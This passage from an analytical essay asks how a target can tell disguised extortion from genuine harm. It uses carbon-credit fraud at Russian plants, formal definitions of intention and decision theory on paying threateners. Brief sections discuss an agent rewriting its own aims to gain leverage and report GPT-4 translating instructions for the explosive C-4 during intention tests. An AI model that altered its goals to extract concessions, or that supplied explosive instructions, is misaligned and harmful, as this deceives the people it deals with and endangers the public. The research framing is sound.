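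Two of the projects began with safeguards against producing waste to earn credits. In June 2011, new calculation rules removed the safeguards, retroactive to the start of 2010. Credits were then selling for more than €10, well above the cost of destroying the gas. Schneider and Kollmuss found in the monitoring data that waste rose abruptly, starting in the second quarter of 2011, to unprecedented levels at these plants. It rose for both gases, and most of the increase came from more waste per tonne of product rather than from higher production.

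The third project covered SF6 at Perm and never had safeguards. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that waste there equalled 16.9% of useful output between 2008 and 2010, up from 2% before the plant could earn credits. Schneider and Kollmuss estimated that, across all the plants, the authorities had issued 28 to 33 million credits too many, or 66% to 79% of the credits for the periods without safeguards.

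This pattern is hard to explain innocently. A better-run process makes less HFC-23 and more refrigerant, so a manager who couldn't earn credits would normally try to keep the waste down. A switch to purer gas might explain a rise in SF6 waste at one plant, since the amount of waste depends partly on how pure the product has to be. But it would not explain why HFC-23 also rose, or why the increases coincided with the chance to earn more credits.

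The data show less clearly whether the plants really made all this gas. The operators of the Perm SF6 project drew it up in 2011 and 2012 and claimed credits back to 2008, so its high early figures predate its approval. Managers may have produced more gas because they expected credits, or they may have overstated the figures afterwards. Kollmuss and colleagues also found periods in which plants reported burning more HFC-23 than they had produced. Russia's national inventory put SF6 emissions at no more than 53 tonnes a year before the projects started, yet the projects claimed to prevent between 93 and 199 tonnes a year. If the plants never made some of the gas they reported, the operators' conduct was closer to fraud than to leverage.

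The plants' own explanations do little to clarify the motive. The original project documents said that the sites already burned some of their HFC-23 before the scheme began, which would have reduced the credits they could claim. In 2011 the operators said this was wrong and that they had burned none. One auditing firm had confirmed the first account, and another confirmed the second. Neither company responded when *Nature* asked for comment, Scientific American notes. The evidence therefore supports the claim that credits caused the rise in reported waste, but it doesn't show who decided on the increase or how they justified it to themselves.

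The harm was also indirect. Yeo (2015) explains in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* that the plants destroyed the extra gas that earned them credits. The damage came from the buyers, who used the credits to justify their own emissions although Russia had made no real reduction.

### When the payer isn't fooled

The disguises described so far work by misleading the target. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a comment on Schneider's article, Calel (2011) argues that the CDM would have had the same problem even if its board had known exactly what each developer would have done without credits.

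In Calel's model a developer chooses between an ordinary use of its money and a polluting project, and the board then decides whether to issue credits for cleaning the project up. Let A be the value to the developer of the ordinary use, B the value of the polluting project without credits, R the revenue from credits and C the cost of the clean-up. If we leave out the small share of the pollution's cost that falls on the developer, the troublesome cases are those where

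B + R − C > A > B.

The threatener's plant fits, since 9 + 21 − 1 = 29 and 29 > 10 > 9. Once the project exists, the board must either pay for the clean-up or let the pollution continue. Paying is better for the public, so the board pays. The developer expects this and builds. Even if the board announces beforehand that it will refuse to pay, the developer doesn't believe it.

Calel thinks that repeating the game wouldn't help, because the board can't do better than pay a developer who always builds. That seems too pessimistic. He himself notes that a different developer will probably be involved each time, and a newcomer who faces a board with a firm record of refusing does worse by building. The suspension of 2010 also suggests that the board could refuse when under enough pressure. But his main point is right. Exposing a disguise doesn't help a target that will pay anyway, and a threatener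 doesn't need a disguise against such a target.

### A delegate who can't negotiate

A threatener can put somebody else in charge of the harm. Suppose it hires a manager for the dirty plant on a fixed salary and forbids her to fit a filter for less than 21. If the target asks why the plant is dirty, she can truthfully say she is following instructions. She gains nothing if the target pays, and she would run the plant the same way if it never did. Judged on her own aims, she passes both the intention criterion and the no-payment test. A polite customer service agent who has no power to give a refund is a mild version of this.

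The leverage lies in the owner's decision to build the plant and appoint her, so the target has to apply the test to that decision. A delegate doesn't need to be a person. A driver should swerve to avoid a boulder that has come loose by itself, and a target that refused to give way to anything without a mind would soon get hurt. That gives a threatener a reason to make its harm look as much like a loose boulder as it can. Under the disregard rule, it matters whether someone pushed the boulder to make the driver swerve.

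Selling the plant hides the decision more thoroughly. A buyer who expects the target to pay for a filter might give the threatener 25 for a dirty plant. The threatener then has its profit, and the buyer can truthfully say that it didn't create the harm. If the target pays because the buyer is innocent, someone will buy the next dirty plant too. If the target is known to refuse, nobody will pay extra for a dirty plant in expectation of that payment, and the threatener will have no reason to build one. The harm must therefore still count as coercive after the plant is sold, even though this is hard on a buyer who was careless or badly informed.

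### An agent that changes its own aims

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* described an agent that changed its goals so that nobody would gain by blackmailing it. A threatener could use the same method for the opposite purpose. If it altered itself to value a dirty plant at 12 instead of 9, it would sincerely want the plant, would build it without payment, and would honestly say so under any questioning.

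Judged by the threatener's old values, a 5% chance of payment is enough to make the change worthwhile, as it was for lying. But the change makes payment much more likely, because a target that pays every owner who sincerely wants a dirty plant will pay this one every time.

The target can still identify the leverage by applying the no-payment test to the agent's change of aims. The agent would not have changed its aims if it had been sure that no payment would follow. But the target has to look into the agent's history to discover this, because nothing in the agent's present aims will reveal it.

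It isn't obvious how far back to trace an agent's aims, since all aims come from somewhere and most agents didn't choose theirs. Because targets pay people whose motives are sincere, a company might hire a chief executive who really does prefer dirty plants. She hasn't changed her own aims, but the company has obtained a sincere motive by hiring her. A reasonable place to stop is the last point at which somebody shaped the aims with the target's payment in mind. If nobody ever did, the agent is as genuine as any other, even if its tastes are unpleasant.

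### Selection without intent

Sometimes nobody intends to gain leverage. The street photographers who happen to work where affairs are common never set out to blackmail anyone, but they are the ones who can make a living from their pictures. Similarly, suppose that half the firms in an industry build dirty plants and half build clean ones, out of habit, and that a dirty plant earns 9 and a clean one 10. If the target pays for filters, the dirty firms earn 29 and can expand, while the clean firms still earn 10 and gradually disappear. After some years almost every plant is dirty, though none of the owners has ever thought about leverage.

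As with the photographers, only the known-refuser test catches this. Clean firms would have an advantage of only 1 if the target never paid, whereas payment gives dirty firms an advantage of 19. An industry may therefore turn dirty much faster when the target pays than it turns clean again after the target stops paying.

When harm grows, a target can sometimes tell selection from deliberate leverage by checking whether harmful firms replaced harmless ones or existing firms changed what they do. Selection would be a poor explanation for the Russian plants, since the same factories reported far more waste within months of a rule change.

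## Inferring motive from conduct

A threatener may need to hide only one fact to pass as genuine, but everything it does afterwards has to fit the lie, so its conduct can give the target evidence. Even if the owner is an opaque agent, meaning one whose reasoning and aims others cannot inspect, the target can see what it built, when it built it, and how it responds to offers. This conduct doesn't prove a motive, and it is evidence of leverage only to the extent that threateners behave that way more often than genuine owners do.

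### Signs in the harm itself

The most direct sign of disguised leverage is that the owner passed over a harmless method that would have suited it better. In the running example, whose figures are all invented, a clean plant is worth 10 to the threatener and a dirty one 9. A target that could see both figures would need no other evidence, but usually it can see only what filters cost and what similar firms build. If most firms in the trade build clean plants without being paid to, the owner of a dirty one needs to explain its choice. The owner can invent a private advantage that outsiders can't check, such as a secret process that works only without a filter. Some owners who aren't seeking leverage also pass over better methods, through habit or ignorance.

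To infer the motive, the target also has to compare the plant with the right alternative. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives the example of a rescuer who can save two men and ruin his new shoes, save one man and keep them, or do nothing. He values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and the trouble of any rescue subtracts 1. He therefore saves one man (10 − 1 = 9) rather than both (20 − 10.5 − 1 = 8.5). If we compare his choice with doing nothing, the only aim we can see is saving a life. His concern for his shoes shows up only when we compare his choice with saving both men. Likewise, the threatener's motive shows up only when we compare its dirty plant with a clean one, rather than with no plant.

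Another sign is that the harm matches what this particular target dislikes. Alice, who threatened to mistreat animals because Bob cared about them, would presumably have chosen something else if Bob had cared about forests. A match is strong evidence when the target's dislikes are unusual, but weak when nearly everyone shares them, as with smoke. A threatener can avoid this sign by starting with a common kind of harmful business and then looking for someone who minds it more than most people do. People acting out of spite also choose harms that closely match what their victims dislike, as Coquerel perhaps did with his spikes, so the target can't tell from a close match whether refusing will deter anyone.

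Harm is also suspicious when it begins as payment becomes possible, as with the Russian factories whose reported waste rose within months of a change in the crediting rules. But a single coincidence of dates may have an innocent cause. A town that grows rich can afford filters, and it also buys more of whatever the plant makes, so the plant may expand for ordinary reasons. The target can check whether similar owners elsewhere, with no prospect of payment, expanded at the same time. A patient threatener that foresees the target paying one day will start early, before anyone has mentioned money. It gives up little, because a dirty plant is worth only 1 less to it than a clean one. The best evidence from timing therefore comes when payment becomes possible through a change that nobody expected.

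Harm that rises and falls with the payment on offer is better evidence of motive than a single date, because the target can vary the offer itself. The target could offer similar owners different prices at random and see who pollutes more. A genuine owner's output should depend mainly on the market for its product. But each offer gives owners a reason to pollute, so the experiment may create some of the harm it measures. A threatener can defeat this test by choosing a level of harm at the start and never changing it. It then gives up whatever it could have earned by adding more, but can still collect the basic payment of 21.

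### Offering to pay for the filter

The target can also offer to pay only the cost of a filter. Once the plant is running, neither kind of owner loses by accepting. The genuine owner receives 1, spends it on the filter and still has a plant worth 12, while the threatener still has one worth 9. The only financial reason to refuse is the hope of getting 21 later.

A genuine owner may also feel that temptation, but it is already 2 better off than it would have been with a clean plant, and it may never have thought of the filter as something to sell. The threatener is 1 worse off than with a clean plant, so if it accepts at cost, its scheme has failed. A record of accepting at cost would also make it harder to demand more for the next plant. We therefore expect threateners to refuse more often, though not always. Some genuine owners will also refuse, because fitting the filter would stop production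 or they don't want the target's engineers on the site.

Suppose that genuine owners refuse 5% of the time and threateners 60%, and that before making the offer the target thinks the two kinds equally likely. These figures are invented too. Among 200 owners, we would expect the following:

| | Refuse | Accept |
|---|---|---|
| 100 genuine owners | 5 | 95 |
| 100 threateners | 60 | 40 |

Of the 65 owners who refuse, 60 are threateners, so a refusal raises the probability that an owner is a threatener from 50% to about 92%. Of the 135 who accept, 40 are threateners, so acceptance lowers that probability only to about 30%. Refusal is the stronger evidence because genuine owners rarely refuse, while many threateners accept. The false pass rate, the share of threateners who accept and so pass as genuine, is 40%.

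The same calculation can be done with odds. The target multiplies its starting odds that it faces a threatener by the rate of the conduct among threateners divided by the rate among others. For a refusal, that ratio is 60/5, or 12, which turns even odds into 12 to 1. For an acceptance, it is 40/95, or about 0.42.

The starting odds matter a great deal. If only one owner in ten is a threatener, then among 1,000 owners, 60 threateners and 45 genuine owners refuse. The probability that an owner who refuses is a threatener is then only 57%, and a target that treated every refusal as proof would be wrong almost half the time.

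Combining signs requires similar care. If suspicious timing were three times as common among threateners as among genuine owners, a refusal together with suspicious timing would suggest odds of 36 to 1, or 97%, that the owner is a threatener. That figure is right only if the two signs occur independently within each group. A genuine owner that distrusts the target may reject the target's filter, keep out its inspectors and refuse to open its own accounts, all because of that distrust. Counting these refusals as three separate signs would greatly overstate the case against the owner.

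The response to the offer is harder to fake than the other signs because a threatener that accepts has lost money on the plant. It might still accept to earn trust. Suppose it builds two dirty plants, takes a filter at cost for the first, and hopes to sell one for 21 at the second. If r is the chance that the reassured target pays, the threatener expects 9 + 9 + 20r from the two plants, against 20 from two clean ones, so the plan is worthwhile when r is above 10%. A target shouldn't trust an owner over a large plant just because it behaved well over a small one.

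### Does the threatener have to give itself away?

One might argue that leverage can never be wholly hidden. A threatener gains nothing unless the target learns that a concession will stop the harm, so it must at some point hint that it would accept one. An owner who simply wanted the plant would have less reason to do so. On this view, the target need only wait for that hint to detect the leverage.

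The target must believe that payment will work, but it needn't learn this from the threatener, since a worried target may ask about a filter unprompted. If the target is known for buying filters, the threatener can build the plant, say nothing and wait for an offer. It can then act surprised, complain about the inconvenience and settle for 21 with apparent reluctance, and the target will correctly remember that it proposed the deal itself.

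A weaker version of the argument still holds. To work as leverage, the harm must be something the owner can stop, and the target must be able to find that out. An owner can't sell the removal of an irreversible harm, although it might inflict one to make its next threat more believable. If an owner says it would never want a filter but has left a fitting for one in the chimney, it can still add one later. That is mildly suspicious, but a careful owner with no hidden motive might do the same in case the law changes.

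The target could restore some of the argument's force by never making the first offer. Threateners would then have to speak up or go unpaid. But some genuine owners don't know how much harm they are doing, or that anyone would pay to stop it, so they would stay silent. Each time, the target would lose 50 when it could have lost 21. A threatener could also get around the policy by sending someone else, such as a filter salesman, to raise the subject.

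### Intention and side effects

These signs are clues to what the owner would have done if it had gained nothing from the harm. Computer scientists have tried to turn that question into an exact definition of intention, mainly to apply the word to AI systems without guessing at what goes on inside them. Under the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024), an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have served it equally well, had that action been certain to bring about the same outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were sure to grow anyway, she wouldn't bother, so she intends the growth.

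Side effects fail this test. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would still want the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it. He did intend to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the money were certain to arrive without the fire. The definition covers only what lawyers call direct intent. Indirect intent also includes side effects the agent was almost certain would follow.

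Formally, an agent that follows a policy π, when it could have followed π′, intends a set of outcomes Y if

expected value of π ≤ expected value of π′ with Y fixed as π would have made it,

and no smaller set would be enough. An outcome counts as intended if it belongs to such a set. Ward and colleagues add the condition about smaller sets to keep side effects out, and they allow several outcomes in a set because people often act for more than one reason.

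For the threatener, π is building the dirty plant, which is worth 9 + 20p, where p is the chance of payment. If the harm would exist whichever plant it built, with the same chance of selling its removal, the clean plant would be worth more, at 10 + 20p, so the threatener intends the harm. A genuine owner that expects no payment gets 12 from the dirty plant and 10 from the clean one, whether or not the harm would exist anyway. This owner would still build the dirty plant, so the harm is a side effect, as with Alice's car.

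A genuine owner that hopes to be paid is harder to classify. Its dirty plant is worth 12 + 20p. A clean plant is worth 2 less if only the harm is guaranteed, and 20p less if only the extra production is guaranteed. The smallest set of guaranteed effects that makes the clean plant just as good contains both, so the owner intends the harm. By this definition, even a slight hope of payment makes the harm intended, although the owner would have built the dirty plant without that hope. This is the broader reading of the intention criterion, which makes the target turn down good deals.

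Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, whose earlier definition Ward and colleagues built on, reach a similar conclusion about a man named Louis, who plants a bomb at a table where two people are having lunch. Louis wants both dead and would have planted the bomb to kill either one alone, so they conclude that he intends both deaths. That seems right for murder, where a second motive doesn't excuse the first. It is less useful for deciding whether to give in to a demand, because the target needs to know whether refusing would have prevented the harm.

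A legal test quoted in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) fits the target's purpose better. Under this test, people intend an effect if they would consider the action a failure without it. If no payment comes, the threatener has 9 when it could have had 10, so its plan has failed. The genuine owner has 12 and is only disappointed. This result agrees with the no-payment test.

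The two formal definitions differ in how they treat uncertain outcomes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first identify which features of the world an agent is trying to affect, then say that it intends the best result it considers possible. Ward and colleagues object that the best result may be one the agent can't influence. Their example is a recommendation algorithm that gains when people watch videos and gains most when a viewer falls asleep with the app running. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's older definition, the algorithm intends only the viewing that happens during sleep, which it did nothing to cause. Similarly, a threatener that expected 21 but thought 40 barely possible would intend only the 40. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that "hopes" is often a better word than "intends" when the outcome is a gamble.

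The newer definition also has an awkward consequence. It counts an outcome as intended only in the circumstances where the outcome helps the agent. A threatener gains from the harm only if the target gives in, so the definition, taken literally, implies that harm to a target that refuses was unintended. A designer can avoid this by looking at the owner's reasons when it decided to build, before it knew what the target would do.

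Both approaches also depend on how we describe the situation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that someone diverts onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop before it reaches five others. The person who diverts it intends the man's death if we treat the collision and the death as one event, but intends only the collision if we treat them as separate events. The owner of a polluting plant could likewise claim to have intended only the smoke that worried the target, not the illness that followed. The no-payment test rules out this excuse, because without the prospect of payment there would have been neither smoke nor illness.

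Later work hasn't settled on a definition of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that a standard textbook called the attempt to define intention formally "the road to hell". It proposes a graded measure, the intention quotient, which should stay high while an agent is committed to a goal and fall once the agent believes the goal is achieved or out of reach. That suggests checking whether an owner keeps working to maintain a harm after payment has become impossible. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) keeps Ward and colleagues' definition but applies it to the design of a system, asking whether causing the outcome was the reason for building it that way. The same test applies to a plant manager who has orders not to negotiate.

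### Testing by changing the outcome

Ward and colleagues also give a version of their definition that doesn't require knowing what an agent wants. The observer guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent changes its behaviour. If it does, the outcome was part of its reason for acting. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that always chooses the best policy, whatever the observer changes, and switches policies only when it gains by doing so.

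Researchers applied the method to agents that others had trained to play CoinRun, a video game where the player collects a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it carried on to the end of the level, so it hadn't intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course.

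Ward and colleagues then tried the method on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. When a user reporting a possible heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 said to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues took this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical attention. In another conversation, they told it to make the user say "banana". It stopped trying once the user said "banana", but not when the user said "apple". These few illustrative conversations don't show how often the method would be right.

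The test went wrong in one trial. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user repeated the request and said they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4, since it refused once the user already knew how. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the user mentioned C-4. Or it may have known all along, and the mention made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the added statement did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4.

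The target could run a similar test before a plant exists by promising to pay the owner 20 regardless of what it builds. The threatener would get 30 from a clean plant and 29 from a dirty one, so it would build clean. The genuine owner would get 32 from a dirty plant and 30 from a clean one, so it would build dirty. But this costs the target 20 each time, and people with no plans to build anything would come forward to claim the money. Announcing that it will never pay would separate the two kinds just as well and cost the target much less, if owners believe it. As with GPT-4, the announcement may have other effects, since an owner that realises it is being watched may build clean this time and wait for the target to lose interest.

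### What conduct can't settle

Even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour wouldn't be enough to work out what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of two hidden things, the agent's aims and its planner, which turns those aims into actions. They show that any set of aims is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. An owner that builds a dirty plant and rejects a filter might want money and pursue it sensibly, or it might want clean air and be so confused that it always does the opposite of what would help.

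Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't rule out the second explanation, even if it seems absurd, by preferring the simpler one. Reversing both the aims and the planner gives the same behaviour and takes almost no extra description. Some useless explanations are even simpler than the sensible one, such as an agent that wants nothing and just happens to act this way. To rule these out, the observer has to make assumptions about how rational the agent is or what it is likely to want, and no amount of observation will supply them.

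This matters more for the intention criterion than for the no-payment test. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation the model covers. If the model includes a situation in which nobody pays, the observer can apply the no-payment test without knowing what the agent wants, but the same knowledge doesn't settle what the agent intends. A real target sees the owner only in a world where payment is possible, so it has to guess what the owner would do if payment were impossible. It will base that guess on ordinary assumptions, such as that firms usually prefer more money to less, which are reasonable for most plant owners but much less reliable for an unfamiliar civilization or a new kind of AI system.

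Real owners can also act in ways that hide their motive. The figures of 5% and 60% describe owners who don't know that the filter offer is a test. Threateners who know have a reason to refuse less often. If their refusal rate fell to 10%, a refusal would raise the probability of a threatener from 50% to only 67%, and if it fell to 5%, the target would learn nothing from a refusal. The target could publish its rule against paying for leverage, which has to be public to deter anyone, but keep the signs it looks for secret. Conduct from before the rule existed is also better evidence, because nobody had a reason to stage it.

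### How people judge side effects

The person weighing the evidence can also introduce errors. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a profitable new programme. Half were told that the programme would also harm the environment, and half that it would help. In both versions, the chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. Of those told about the harm, 82% said he had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those told about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally.

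In a second experiment, 42 people read a story about a lieutenant sending soldiers up a hill. In the harmful version, 77% called the effect intentional, compared with 30% in the helpful version. Across both experiments, blame for the harmful character averaged 4.8 out of 6, while praise for the helpful one averaged 1.4. People who assigned more blame or praise were also more likely to call the effect intentional.

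The chairman is a genuine owner. He wants the profit, doesn't expect to be paid to stop the harm, and would go ahead even if he were sure he never would be. A judge who treats intentional harm as proof of leverage will turn away many people like him whom the target should be dealing with.

The result has mostly held up. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two successful repeats from 2018. One, a large international project, found a somewhat stronger effect than the original. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) gave the chairman story to 2,295 people drawn at random from the German population. Of these, 90.5% called the harm intentional and 7.5% called the help intentional. The gap was about 11 percentage points wider among managers than among non-managers, and about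 20 points narrower among first-generation immigrants than among native Germans, though the paper presents these comparisons as exploratory.

At least one replication failed. The Persian-language article *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب* ("Measuring the replicability of the Knobe effect") reports that 416 Iranian students didn't show the pattern in any of 16 stories. With only 26 students per story, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but it should have detected an effect as large as the German one.

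Psychologists also disagree about what the answers mean. In experiments described in *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?*, people who could choose among several descriptions of what the agent had done distinguished between causing a harm knowingly and causing it intentionally. They rarely chose "intentionally", even for immoral acts. Some of Knobe's respondents may have answered yes because answering no would have seemed to excuse the chairman.

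People can tell a means from a side effect in other settings. In *Many Labs 2*, the international project in FORRT's list, 71% of participants thought it permissible to divert a train so that it killed one person instead of five, but only 17% thought it permissible to push a man in front of the train to save five. Part of that gap may come from the pushing, and the gap was smaller in a second pair of stories, at 64% against 53%.

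Replacing human judges with language models may not remove the bias. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compared Llama, Mistral and Gemma before and after fine-tuning, the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Before fine-tuning, the models rated good and bad side effects as about equally intentional. Afterwards, they leaned towards calling the bad ones intentional, as most people do. For either kind of judge, a safer question is whether the owner would have built the plant if sure that nobody would pay, with the blame the owner deserves recorded separately.

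## Choosing a standard of proof

When an owner's conduct leaves its motive in doubt, the target must decide how sure to be before it pays. A court usually settles a similar question by weighing the mistakes it could make in the case before it, but a target that reasoned this way would pay every owner. In the running example, which uses invented figures, buying a filter for a plant that is already operating saves the target 50 − 21 = 29, even when the target is certain that the owner built the plant to extort it.

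The target's reason to refuse is that owners who haven't built yet will look at how it treats those who have. So it has to choose its standard of proof as a policy and compare policies by what they lead owners to build.

### Ten genuine owners and ninety threateners

Suppose 100 owners are about to build plants, of whom 10 are genuine and 90 are potential threateners. The genuine owners build dirty plants under any policy. The potential threateners do so only if they expect a payoff above the 10 they would get from a clean plant.

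If the target pays everyone, all 100 build dirty plants, and the filters cost it 100 × 21 = 2,100. If it never pays, the threateners build clean plants and only the 10 genuine owners do harm, which costs the target 10 × 50 = 500. Never paying is much cheaper, although the target would save 29 by paying for each genuine owner's filter.

The target can also pay only the owners who pass a test of motive. Suppose 90% of genuine owners pass. Out of ten genuine owners, nine receive 21 each and the tenth runs its plant without a filter, for a loss of 189 + 50 = 239. If the false pass rate is 5% or less, a dirty plant is worth no more than 10 to a threatener. Assuming threateners with nothing to gain build clean plants, the loss stays at 239.

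At a false pass rate of 10%, a dirty plant is worth 9 + 20 × 0.1 = 11 to a threatener, so all 90 threateners build one. Nine pass and collect a total of 189. The other 81 fail and run their plants unfiltered, which costs the target 4,050.

| Policy | Threateners who build dirty plants | Target's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone | 90 | 2,100 |
| Pay no one | 0 | 500 |
| Pay owners who pass, false pass rate 5% | 0 | 239 |
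| Pay owners who pass, false pass rate 10% | 90 | 4,478 |

If the target uses a test that catches nine threateners out of ten, it loses more than twice as much as it would by having no test and paying everyone. Threateners still have enough hope of being paid to build, and the target then refuses most of them. Whenever a test doesn't deter threateners, the target would do better to pay everyone, because each refusal adds 29 to its loss. The loss is greatest just above the 5% limit, at about 4,600, and falls as the test gets worse because the target buys more filters.

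The limit comes from a general condition:

false pass rate × net payment ≤ cost of the disguise.

The threatener keeps a net payment of 20 after fitting the filter. The disguise costs it 1, because a dirty plant is worth 1 less to it than a clean one. If a dirty plant were worth only 5 to the threatener, the disguise would cost 5, and a false pass rate of 25% would be low enough. A lower price also allows a higher false pass rate, and if the target paid only the filter's cost, the threatener would have nothing to gain.

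This standard limits the false pass rate but does not directly set how confident the target must be that a particular owner is genuine. At a false pass rate of 10%, nine genuine owners and nine threateners pass, so an owner who passes is 50% likely to be genuine. At 5%, no threatener has built a dirty plant, so every owner who passes is genuine. The test is only somewhat better, but the target's confidence has doubled because threateners no longer take it.

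The condition doesn't depend on the number of threateners, so a test that deters 90 would also deter 900. The number does matter if the target has no usable test. With 13 or fewer threateners alongside the 10 genuine owners, paying everyone costs at most 23 × 21 = 483, which is less than the 500 the target would lose by refusing everyone.

If the policy succeeds, the target will also be tempted to abandon it. Once the threateners stay away, the target knows that every dirty plant belongs to a genuine owner, including the one who failed the test. Paying that owner would save 29. But if threateners expect to be paid even when they fail the test, all 90 will build. The target therefore has to refuse to pay an owner it believes is genuine in order to keep its standard.

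The target can refuse many genuine owners and still do better than if it refused everyone. As long as the threateners stay away, its loss is 500 − 290t, where t is the share of genuine owners who pass. If only one in ten passes, the target loses 471, compared with 500 if it refuses everyone. A designer should therefore first get the false pass rate below the limit, and then see how many genuine owners the test can let through.

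That may take several tests. In the invented figures for the offer of a filter at cost, 40% of threateners accepted and passed as genuine, eight times too many. If an owner had to pass three independent tests of that quality, 6.4% of threateners would still succeed. With four tests, about 2.6% of threateners and 81% of genuine owners would succeed, and the target would lose about 264. But independence is a strong assumption, because a threatener that has prepared well for one test has probably prepared for the others.

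The limit is this sharp only because every threatener gives up exactly 1 for the disguise. Suppose instead that the amount varies evenly between 0 and 2 across the 90 threateners. At a false pass rate of 1%, a threatener expects to gain 0.2 from the chance of payment, so the nine who would give up less than that will build. The target loses about 447 to them, which brings the total to 686, and it would have done better to refuse everyone. The test would be worth using only if its false pass rate were below about 0.6%. A target that knows little about its threateners should plan for those who give up the least, even if the average threatener is much easier to deter.

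Threateners also act on the false pass rate they expect, which may differ from the real one. If the real rate is 3% but they believe it is 10%, all 90 build and the target loses about 4,660. A strict test therefore needs a public record of refusals.

### Giving in at random

A target without a good test can still limit its chance of giving in by deciding at random. Some decision theorists recommend this for threats and unfair demands in general. They suggest giving in often, but not quite often enough for the other side to gain by making the demand.

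In the simplest case, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose the second player thinks $5 each is fair, but the first offers $4 and keeps $6. If the second accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, the first expects slightly less than $5 and would have done better to make a fair offer. The second player still gets $4 most of the time, whereas someone who refused every unfair offer would get nothing.

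The same method works in Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if neither does, they crash and each loses 100. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an average gain of 2, so we can treat 2 as the fair result.

Suppose one driver commits to going straight. If the other swerves 97% of the time, the committed driver expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than 2, so committing isn't worthwhile. The driver who usually swerves expects to lose about 4, far less than the 100 they would lose by never giving way to a committed driver.

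With the plant, the same method lets the target pay only 5% of the time. The threateners then stay away, and the genuine owners cost the target 10 × (0.05 × 21 + 0.95 × 50) = 485.5, only 14.5 less than if it never paid.

The two cases differ so much because of what a threatener loses when the other side refuses. Measured against not making the threat at all, the highest safe probability of giving in is

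loss if the target refuses ÷ (loss if the target refuses + gain if the target gives in).

For the committed driver this is 102/(102 + 3), or about 97%, and for the owner of the plant it is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. A 3% chance of a crash deters a driver because a crash would be so bad for them. Someone who carries out a disguised harm loses almost nothing by it, so the target can deter them only by refusing nearly every time.

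Random payment is more useful in combination with a test. If 10% of threateners pass, the target can pay half of those who pass, which brings a threatener's chance of payment back down to 5%. It then pays 45% of genuine owners and loses 369.5. For any test with a false pass rate f above 5%, the lowest loss the target can reach in this way is

500 − 14.5 × t/f,

where t is again the share of genuine owners who pass. With no test at all, t and f are both 100% and the loss is 485.5. So a test that lets through too many threateners may still help, provided that genuine owners pass it much more often than threateners do.

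To use this method, the target has to know roughly what the threatener stands to gain and lose. The method's proponents advise refusing outright when the target has no idea. Small errors can cause large losses. If the disguise cost 0.9 instead of 1, a target that paid 5% of the time would attract all 90 threateners and lose about 4,855. Paying 4% of the time gives up only 2.9, so the target should stay well below the limit.

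### Stones and boulders

Advocates of giving in at random extend their advice to opponents that can't respond to anything, such as an imagined stone with "Threat" written on it. They recommend treating the stone like any other player who made the same demand, regardless of what goes on inside it. If stones got better terms than thinking opponents, people would throw more stones and opponents would make themselves more like stones.

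Critics answer that a driver should obviously swerve for a loose boulder, or for a charging animal too simple to predict what drivers will do. If targets give way in such cases, an agent could gain by disguising a harm as one of them, or by deliberately never thinking about how the target will respond.

Defenders reply that the driver should swerve unless swerving will lead to more boulders. It would if an agent had pushed the boulder, or turned itself into one, because it expected drivers to swerve.

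That reply seems right about what the target should aim for, but accepting it means giving up the advice to ignore what goes on inside the opponent. Two boulders rolling at the same speed may call for different responses because of how they started, which the driver can't see. Suppose bandits demand half of a village's wheat and say that otherwise they will kill the farmers and take all of it. If they would really prefer to do that, the demand passes the no-payment test and the farmers do better to hand over half. Bandits who would hate a fight therefore have a reason to look bloodthirsty, and the farmers have to guess at their motives.

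In the plant example, ignoring owners' motives means giving them all the same 5% chance of payment, for a loss of 485.5. Asking how each plant came about is a test that helps only if genuine owners pass more often than threateners. On an ordinary mountain road, the driver needs no test because hardly anyone can profit by pushing boulders at cars. Like a target who faces very few threateners, the driver loses least by giving way every time. That would change if robbers learned to stop cars with boulders.

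### Threateners can commit too

These calculations all assume that the target settles its policy first and that threateners adjust to it. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, questions whether we can rely on that order. He points out that an agent can commit to a high demand and leave the other to adjust, so the reasoning that an agent will lower its demand when it sees another's commitment to refuse high ones "can just be turned on its head."

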